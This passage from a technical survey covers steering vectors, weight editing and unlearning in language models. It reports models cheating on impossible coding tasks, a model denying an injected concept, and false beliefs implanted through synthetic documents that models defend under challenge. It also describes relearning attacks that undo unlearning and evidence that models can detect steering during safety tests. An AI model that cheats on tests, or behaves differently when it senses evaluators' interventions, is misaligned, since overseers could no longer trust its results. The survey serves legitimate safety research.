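The same researchers tested several of these methods on tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, which a model can pass only by cheating. They took directions from 24 recorded runs and used eight more to choose the settings and the layer, picking the layer where the direction best separated cheating from declining.

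They also built an "optimised" vector and a "rules" vector. For the optimised vector, they froze the model and used gradient descent on the vector itself to make sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more likely and 108 recorded cheating sentences less likely. The rules vector came from passages in which the model cited a written list of rules against cheating. They mostly used the rules vector with a floor, which raises the projection to a set minimum when it is lower.

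| Intervention | Cheated on impossible tasks | Submitted honestly | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Mean difference, adding −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Mean difference, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Mean difference, capped at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Optimised vector, adding 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Rules vector, floor of 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |

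Each row is based on 60 runs per kind of task, so a solve rate of 75% has a 90% confidence interval of 65% to 83%. The drop in cheating is clear, but the differences in solve rate could be due to chance. Capping changes fewer activations than addition does, which should in principle preserve more of the model's abilities, but no such advantage appears in these results.

The written rules did as well as most of the vectors, but they lost most of their benefit when the task message contradicted them. The steered models were not tested with contradictory messages, and they may be fragile too.

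The most effective vector was also one of the hardest to interpret. A tool that translates directions into words linked the mean-difference vector to "trick" and "disguised", but produced almost nothing recognisable for the optimised vectors. An engineer can therefore steer a model well without being able to interpret the vector.

The vectors carried over only partly to 309 prompts that did not involve coding. The unsteered model cheated on 42% of them. Subtracting 24 times the mean-difference vector reduced this to 28%, although subtracting 4 times the vector had been enough to nearly eliminate cheating on the coding tasks. The activations had a different distribution on the new prompts, so the researchers had to choose the strengths and thresholds again, using 91 other examples.

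An optimised vector with new target sentences did better. At one strength, it reduced cheating to 12%, while 6% of answers were degenerate, up from 4% without steering. At a higher strength, cheating fell to 6% but degenerate answers rose to 11%.

The mean-difference vector also affected honesty in fiction. When the model wrote short stories in which the main character would lose something by telling the truth, steering towards cheating produced more lies. Steering away from cheating produced fewer, but the effect was weaker.

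### Whether knowing more about the features helps

Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests more narrowly whether methods based on a model's internals control it better than simple methods do.

AxBench compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in each of two layers of two Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model scored the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The detection test measured how well each method identified passages that contained the concept.

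| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three variants | – | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was almost the best at detecting concepts but nearly useless for steering, so being able to read a concept from the activations isn't enough to control it. Sparse autoencoders, which come closest to a readable inventory of what the model represents, did poorly on both tests. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this poor result to the automatically written descriptions of the autoencoders' features.

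Later work supports that diagnosis. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features either respond to a concept in the input or affect the output, but few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoders' steering scores. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead matched features to the tags people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. These features steered about as well as one of the fine-tuning variants in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. Removing the check on output effects made little difference in its tests, so good labels may matter as much as that check.

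The lead that prompting had in *AxBench* has also narrowed. In the benchmark setting for one layer of the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method scored 0.871 when it acted on every layer, compared with 0.731 for prompting. In the setting for one layer of the larger model, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. Prompting still did better on a test of formatting instructions, where the larger model reached 85.7% accuracy with prompting and 71.9% with the best steering method. Combining a prompt with steering achieved up to 93.1%.

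The scores depend on how much damage to the answers the test allows. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) repeated an *AxBench* comparison with a minimum standard for fluency and relevance. Raising the minimum from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced a gap between methods from 186 percentage points to 46, although their order did not change. Stricter standards lowered the strongest methods' scores most. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that the concepts in *AxBench* come from sparse autoencoder features and are often very fine-grained, so the ranking may not hold for broad traits such as honesty.

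Knowing more about the internals has therefore helped when it meant knowing how a feature affects the output. Much of that knowledge comes from labelled examples and trial runs, and Heyman and Vandeputte obtain it by copying the effects of successful prompts.

### Vectors that fail on some inputs

An intervention can improve answers on average while making some of them worse. Suppose that for half of all questions, the activations for cheerful answers lie 4 units further along some direction than those for neutral ones, and for the other half they lie 2 units further back. The mean difference is +1, so adding it to the activations makes the first half of the answers more cheerful and the second half less so.

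Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and where the two kinds of example were well separated along *v*. An engineer can check both conditions before steering.

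Rewriting the training prompts in seven ways gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single direction is often a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. If so, collecting more examples of the same kind won't fix the unreliable cases. Braun also reviews earlier studies in which vectors had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, and carried over poorly when the prompt changed.

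Some steering failures don't show up in the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports five measurements for each prompt on which steering failed to make the intended token the model's top choice. In the most common type of failure, the prompt's activation pointed against the steering direction. In another, the network was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no useful effect. But between 10% and 35% of failures looked the same as successes on all five measurements. The intended token ranked second to fifth in these cases, so an engineer could find the failure by looking at the output probabilities. Engineers who monitor the activations therefore still need to test the steered model's output.

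### Whether a model notices

Researchers who use steering in safety tests often assume that the model cannot detect the interference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests this assumption on Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that concept. A prompt told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

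At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A model can therefore deny an intervention that is visibly changing its answer. When the model was asked only about anything unusual, without an explanation of the set-up, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness.

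An injection can also change what a model reports about its own intentions. When Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer and asked about it, the model called it an accident. The model described the word as intended after Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word.

Models detect an injection more easily than they identify its content. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also evidence that injections make models more inclined to answer "yes", which would explain some results more simply. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions, and found that Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often. Models may still only be noticing that something is odd, since they cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulated input. *Emergent Introspection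 in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tested Qwen and Llama models, also distinguishes noticing an injection from knowing its content.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the ability in open models. Before any chat training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

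The researchers then used a partial patch to test whether a single direction explained which concepts the model detected. They took concepts that the model usually detected and replaced their projection onto that direction with the projection of a concept it usually missed. Detection fell from 66% to 39%. Swapping everything except that projection reduced detection to 44%, so both parts contribute to detection.

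Training can make detection far more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report injections. The best model's detection rate on concepts absent from training rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, with no false alarms. In further tests on Gemma 2 9B, the trained model detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the mean differences it had trained on, but missed nearly all others.

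Noticing an injection did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards a particular wrong answer to factual questions, and each gave it more often after the detection training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14% to 40%. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

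Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that evaluators should not assume models can't detect steering. If a steered model behaves well in a test, the vector may have changed the behaviour directly, or the model may have reacted to signs of interference. Comparing the result with the effect of a random vector of the same length would only partly separate these explanations, because the model may be less likely to notice a random vector. In Lindsey's experiments, random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 noticed them at all, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100.

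## Editing weights

Unlike steering, a weight edit lasts without added software. Most research on these edits concerns facts, because facts are easy to state and check. Researchers usually insert false ones, such as "the Space Needle is in Paris", so that the model would not give the new answer without the edit.

### How ROME changes a fact

The best-known method is rank-one model editing (ROME), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (the Space Needle, is in, Seattle) and replaces the object.

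To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the software records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually stops answering "Seattle".
3. In the restoration run, it adds the same noise but copies one clean activation back into place.

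If the probability of "Seattle" is 1% in the corrupted run and 31% in the restoration run, the restored activation has a tracing effect of 30 percentage points. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

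A feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming activations into a vector *k*, and the second, *W*, turns *k* into an output *v* = *Wk*. Meng and colleagues treat this as a key-value store, in which the key *k* identifies a subject and the value *v* encodes what the model has learned about it.

The software finds the subject's key by averaging *k* over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It finds the new value by gradient descent on the block's output, with the weights frozen. It looks for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its completions of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible. It then replaces *W* with

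*W′* = *W* + *u*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *u* = (*v* − *Wk*) / (*kᵀC*⁻¹*k*)

Here *v* is the new value, and *C* is a matrix summarising the layer's other keys. The software estimates *C* from Wikipedia text. Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*. Of the many changes to *W* that would do this, this one changes the other keys' values least, measured by the sum of squares. The change is "rank-one" because all its rows are multiples of the same row.

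As a small example, let *W* have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so its current value is also (1, 1), and the engineer wants (3, 1). The layer also stores two other facts with keys (2, 0) and (0, 1), so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.25, 1), *kᵀC*⁻¹*k* is 1.25, and *u* is (1.6, 0). The edit adds (0.4, 1.6) to the first row:

| Rows of the weight matrix | Value for (1, 1) | Value for (2, 0) | Value for (0, 1) | Squared disturbance to the other two |
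|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Smallest change to the weights: (2, 1), (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 0) | (1, 1) | 5 |
| ROME: (1.4, 1.6), (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (2.8, 0) | (1.6, 1) | 3.2 |

The engineer supplies the fact and the layer, and the software calculates the rest. Nobody needs to know what the 1.4 means.

### Side effects and repeated edits

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. For each edit they checked the original prompt, rewordings of it, and prompts about similar subjects that should not change. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

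| Method | New answer preferred, original prompt | New answer preferred, rewordings | True answer still preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning one layer on the statement | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. But it described the physicist Robert Millikan much as it had before the edit, as working in astronomy and astrophysics. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

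These were good results for 2022, but they show only a narrow kind of success. The edits work in one direction, so changing where the model places the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Some related facts should also change, and a single sentence doesn't specify which. For example, a sentence saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether a year on Earth should still be the same length.

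Repeated edits can also interfere with each other. Suppose the engineer in the small example next changes the value for (2, 0) to (6, 0), using the same *C*. The first row becomes (3, 1.6), and the Space Needle's value changes from (3, 1) to (4.6, 1), which may no longer produce "Paris". Malik (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, cites a 2024 finding by Gu and colleagues that editing can degrade a language model's general abilities. An engineer who makes many edits needs to retest both the earlier edits and the model's unrelated skills.

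Later methods try to limit this damage. MEMIT, from the group that developed ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit allows only changes that preserve the values of a protected set of keys. In the example, adding (0, 2) to the first row gives the Space Needle its new value and protects (2, 0), but it changes the value for (0, 1) to (2, 1). No edit can protect both keys, because keys with two numbers have only two independent directions. Real keys have thousands, but each protected key that points in a new direction leaves fewer directions for edits.

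### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME is based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers between the first and the 28th. They then used ROME to edit the fact at each of those layers and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

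At most layers, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was close to zero, and at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, it was −0.13. If the assumption were right, edits would have worked best where the tracing effect was largest. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on rewordings and similar subjects. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never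 added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues reported that tracing and editing agree when results are averaged over many facts. Both point to the middle layers and the last token of the subject. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing a particular fact doesn't help an engineer choose which layer to edit to change that fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. Suppose three layers contribute 4, 1 and 0 to a score of 5, and an engineer wants a score of 2. Tracing would point to the first layer, but subtracting 3 from any layer's output works, much as rescaling either weight corrects the two-number learner. They admit that this is puzzling, because later layers need the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage.

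Some researchers already skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgements, applied ROME at the layer that a software toolkit sets by default.

### When location does help

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found a case where the location of an edit matters a great deal. They edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts from CounterFact and facts about which of three sports an athlete plays.

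Guo and colleagues distinguish two stages of recall, fact lookup and extraction. During fact lookup, feed-forward blocks add information about an athlete's sport to the activations. During extraction, later components turn this information into an answer. To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They expected causal tracing to favour extraction because it measures only the effect on the final answer.

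They then fine-tuned the chosen components so that the model would give a wrong sport, and also trained on other facts and general text to limit side effects. The main methods they compared changed the same number of weights, except for one that updated the whole model. When they made the question multiple-choice, editing the lookup stage worked best. For randomly chosen athletes, the model picked the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than when they edited any other choice of components.

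They also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten sports after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Probes could still read almost all the original sports from the early layers of models edited with causal tracing.

A learner with three weights shows how both papers can be right. Weight *b* looks up a fact by producing *h* = *bx*, *a* turns *h* into an ordinary answer *ah*, and *c* turns it into a multiple-choice answer *ch*. With *b* = 5 and *a* = *c* = 1, both answers are 5*x*, and the engineer wants 2*x*. Setting *a* to 0.4 corrects the ordinary answer but leaves the multiple-choice answer at 5*x*, while setting *b* to 2 corrects both. Hase and colleagues measured something like the ordinary answer, which both edits correct equally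 well.

The two papers also agree about causal tracing. In Guo and colleagues' tests, editing the components that causal tracing identified often worked no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes worked worse. Knowing which stage of recall a component performs did help.

The benefit varied by task, though. When Guo and colleagues changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of which components to edit worked about equally well. The retraining test distinguished the methods only for the randomly chosen athletes, because relearning was too easy in one of the other tasks and too hard in the rest. On CounterFact, editing 64 facts in four successive batches gave slightly more robust results than editing them all at once, so a few rounds of editing need not be destructive.

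### Implanting a false belief

An edited model may repeat a new fact when asked but fail to use it when another task depends on it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways to make Llama 3.3 70B treat a false fact as true. It described each of 24 facts in several paragraphs, with supporting details and consequences.

For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts per fact and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they split the description into single statements and inserted them with AlphaEdit, which they call state of the art. The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which Højmark and colleagues used to change what o3 had learned about its grader. A language model writes 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, and the engineers fine-tune on a mix of these and an equal number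 of ordinary web pages. The documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

Slocum and colleagues looked for three signs of belief. The first was generality: the model applies the fact without being asked about it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature in code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents passed these tests for most facts, but AlphaEdit mostly failed them.

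The second sign was resistance to challenge. The researchers told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, but models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude that it was true. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, trained in the same way, kept its implanted beliefs with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning and changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

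The third sign was an internal representation similar to that of a true belief. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 ordinary questions to tell true statements from false ones. After prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most implausible claims.

They then made the test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on the statements about 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The results for synthetic documents depended on how plausible the claim was:

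| Kind of false claim | Example | Usually survived challenges? | Harder probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | Missed all of them |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Detected them |
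| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Detected them |

The probe's detection doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe may have picked up on words of surprise, which the synthetic documents used more often than ordinary web pages do.

Models trained on blatantly false claims behaved inconsistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. These claims also needed more varied training data. For one of them, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the rate of answers that fitted the claim from 80% to 50%. An engineer can partly predict how well the training will work from the probability that the original model assigns to the false answer, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success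 on most tests. To do this, the engineer needs the model's output probabilities but doesn't need to search its internals.

AlphaEdit failed partly because the task didn't suit it. The method links one short subject to one short object, such as "the capital of France" to "Rome". Claims such as the exact margin by which a 2022 abortion amendment passed in Kansas don't fit that form. Shortening a claim removes the context that connects it to the rest of the story. In a longer version, the activations that serve as the key also carry information about the surrounding words, so the edit attaches the new value to the wrong thing. Inserting more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help. A value in a brain-like system might be even harder to write as one subject and one object.

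Document training has side effects too. Its basic form made models mention the implanted subject where it didn't belong, such as a particular drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with a marker that the model did not have to predict. The final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

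*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers cannot assume a model believes an implanted fact, because the model may be playing a role or treating the fact as true only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple role-play. A model told to pretend that a claim was true answered direct questions as if it were, but dropped the claim under scrutiny far more readily than the document-trained models did.

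The generality result may not extend to opinions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed their sentiment on directly related questions, but not their behaviour in practical tasks. Fine-tuning on politically slanted conversations did change behaviour in such tasks. The documents may have failed to do so because an opinion of factory farming leaves more room for choice than a baking temperature, which directly determines what to write in an oven's code.

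### Editing by trial and error

ROME relies on a theory of how models store facts. Malik used reinforcement learning to test whether a program could learn to edit a network without such a theory. The program receives the current weights of one layer, changes them, and gets a reward that combines the network's general performance with progress towards the goal of the edit. One version multiplies the weights, and the other adds to them. The program receives no gradients from the network and no description of what any weight does.

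A layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs has 5,000 weights, too many to adjust separately by trial and error. For larger layers, the program therefore chooses two thin matrices and multiplies them, as in a LoRA adapter. For this layer, the thinnest possible matrices contain only 150 numbers in total.

Malik first had the program make a small network forget how to recognise handwritten sevens. Accuracy on sevens fell from 91% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the other digits rose from 92.4% to about 94%. Random changes of the same two types left accuracy on sevens above 80%, so the fall to nearly zero depended on the learned search.

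However, a network that still recognised sevens but never answered "7" would earn the same reward. It might even do slightly better on the other digits, because it could no longer mislabel them as sevens. The result shows that the search found weights that scored well, but not that it removed what the network had learned about sevens.

The other test used a classifier of toxic comments that had learned to treat words such as "black" as signs of toxicity. The program added to the weights of the final layer, which raised accuracy on a test of this bias from 54.5% to 62.2% but lowered general accuracy from 79.7% to 74.9%. Fine-tuning on unbiased data gave a similar trade-off. Malik notes that editing all the layers this way is not yet feasible, because there are too many possible changes for the learning to stay stable.

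The program reads the current weights, so its edits can depend on the learned state, but no person has to interpret those weights. Malik only had to choose a layer to edit and provide a way to score the result.

### What an edit requires

The methods differ in how much of each kind of knowledge they use, although all of them need a test of success:

| Method | Access | Location | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
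| ROME | Reading activations and gradients, writing weights | A layer, often a default | A general theory of how feed-forward blocks store facts |
| Fine-tuning the lookup stage | The same | The layers that look up the fact | Which stage of recall each component performs |
| Synthetic documents | Permission to fine-tune | None | None |
| Malik's search | Reading and writing one layer | A layer | None |

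Editing weights can require only limited access to the model. Slocum and colleagues also implanted beliefs in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, whose weights are private, by fine-tuning on synthetic conversations instead of documents.

How precisely an engineer needs to locate a fact in the model depends on the goal. Knowing a rough range of layers is enough to change an answer, but finding where the model looks up the old fact helps remove it from answers to every kind of question.

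Editing weights mostly requires understanding the general mechanisms by which a model works. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) points out that ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a related method all rely on assumptions about how models store facts, so the researchers checked those assumptions on their own small model before editing it. An engineer who uses such a method on a new kind of network should check them too, but doesn't have to decode individual weights.

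You may even be able to recognise someone else's edit without decoding the weights. ROME adds multiples of one row to all the rows of a matrix. In the small example, this reduced the angle between the two rows from 90 degrees to about 41. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the resulting pattern can help identify the edited layer.

Testing whether an edit worked is the hardest part, because each method can pass its own test and still fail another. Before relying on an edit, an engineer should check whether the old fact still surfaces in several question formats, whether the model uses the new fact in tasks that depend on it, and whether the model's unrelated abilities are intact.

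## Replacing learned state and impairing learning

Engineers have several ways to remove a whole skill from a model, and these are easy to confuse. For example, suppose a learner answers one kind of question with *abx* and another with *cx*. All three weights were 0.1 before training and are now *a* = 1, *b* = 5 and *c* = 3. Only the first skill is unwanted.

| Intervention | Weights afterwards | Answers | What it can still learn |
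|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 5, 3) | 5*x* and 3*x* | Both skills |
| Removing a part | (0.1, 0.1, 3) | 0.01*x* and 3*x* | Both skills |
| Replacing everything | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.01*x* and 0.1*x* | Both skills |
| Stopping learning | (1, 5, 3), with η = 0 | 5*x* and 3*x* | Neither |
| Impairing some learning | (0, 0, 3) | 0 and 3*x* | Only the second |

A learner can reacquire a skill after it has been removed. Setting *a* and *b* to exactly zero prevents this, because both slopes are then zero. Stopping all learning preserves the unwanted skill along with the wanted one.

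### Coarse methods

Rollback replaces the whole learned state with a saved copy. The engineer needs to know which copy to restore, and can find out by testing them. If an unwanted behaviour appeared at some point in training and stayed, about ten tests can find that point among 1,000 copies, because each test halves the range. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) rolled back an image classifier each time before teaching it new classes, restoring the copy from the previous stage that had scored best on held-out pictures.

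Rollback discards everything the model learned after the restored copy was saved, good or bad. The copy may also contain unwanted information that tests don't reveal. In Borkar and colleagues' privacy experiments, models memorised some details that became extractable only after later training.

A more thorough method is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) call this exact unlearning in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*. The engineer has to identify the data but doesn't need to know anything about the old model. Dohare and colleagues note that each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars.

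Engineers can also reinitialise some layers, which means giving them new random weights. They often do this to the final layer when adapting a network to an unrelated task, and they only need to know that this layer produces the output.

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release. This stops learning only while the developer controls the software, since anyone with a copy of the weights can resume training.

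Enough random noise in the weights will remove any skill. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) points out that overwriting a model with noise would make it very resistant to tampering, but also useless.

These methods require almost no knowledge of the model's internals, but they can't separate good learning from bad within the copy, data or layer that the engineer discards. A more selective method needs more information, starting with examples of what to remove and what to keep.

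### Unlearning as an objective

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model to lower the sum

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss is low when it does well on the retain set. The engineer supplies both sets and chooses λ, which controls the balance between the two losses. Gradient descent finds the weights to change.

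Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient difference negates the ordinary loss. Maximum-entropy unlearning pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations on forget examples towards a random direction and keeps those on retain examples close to their original values.

The minus sign causes a problem. If an unwanted answer has probability *p*, the forget loss is ln *p*, which falls without limit as *p* approaches zero. In terms of the score *z* from the calculation about inoculation prompting, the push on *z* has size 1 − *p*, so it gets slightly stronger as the answer becomes rarer. Training can therefore go on damaging the model long after the answer has disappeared. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a different forget loss:

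(2/β) ln(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)ᵝ)

Here *p*₀ is the answer's original probability and β is a setting. With β = 1, the push starts out as strong as before, but it is only about 2% as strong once the answer is a hundred times less likely.

NPO can still make a model useless. Prenkaj and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. On the larger of their two forget sets, a Llama model scored 0.97 for forgetting but 0.00 for usefulness. A model that can't answer anything will pass any test of forgetting, so the forgetting score means little without the usefulness score.

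Unlearning can also damage retained skills in less visible ways. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a model can learn to treat words from the forget set as triggers and then give worse answers to harmless questions that contain them.

### Why suppressed knowledge returns

Suppose an engineer trains the three-weight learner to answer 0 to the first kind of question. With very small steps, *a*² − *b*² stays at −24, so training ends with *a* = 0 and *b* at about 4.90. The learner gives the right answers, but *b* is still large, so the slope for *a* is steep. With η = 0.01, three lessons with the old answer, (1, 5), bring it more than halfway back to 5*x*. An untrained learner with both weights at 0.1 needs more than 60 such lessons to get more than halfway to 5*x*.

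Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in a language model with 100 million weights in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained the model on English and Korean, and trained an "oracle" of the same design on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages, until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised model that had imitated the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

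The result was the same when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division and the wanted one was addition and subtraction. Ordinary unlearning methods can only approximate an oracle's outputs, so improving the approximation is unlikely to make them robust.

Tests of practical methods support the same conclusion. A good test must distinguish knowledge that returns from knowledge the model learns afresh. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes one in which researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the others. It cites an evaluation by Deeb and Roger that found recovery rates above 88% for leading methods.

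The same paper notes that fine-tuning on harmless tasks unrelated to the forgotten subject can accidentally undo unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a case in which a few unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. It also reports the conclusion that unlearning is about as robust as ordinary safety fine-tuning, because both mainly hide knowledge. One explanation in the survey is that NPO leaves the weights at a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights have large effects.

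Newer methods slow relearning but don't prevent it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that brief fine-tuning restored nearly all of a model's performance on hazardous biology. Its own method was the most resistant to relearning from general text, but not from documents on related subjects. Models treated with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned more slowly than those treated with several older methods, but did not match a model retrained without the data. The method in *BLADE* (2026) beat seven others in one comparison before any relearning, but its results also worsened when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forget set.

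Missing knowledge is much harder to restore in models that never saw the data, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. But a company that keeps its weights private may not need that much protection. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that such a company can reapply the unlearning update with little compute after each round of fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that customers request through its service.

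### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues suppressed a skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialised student of the same design to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

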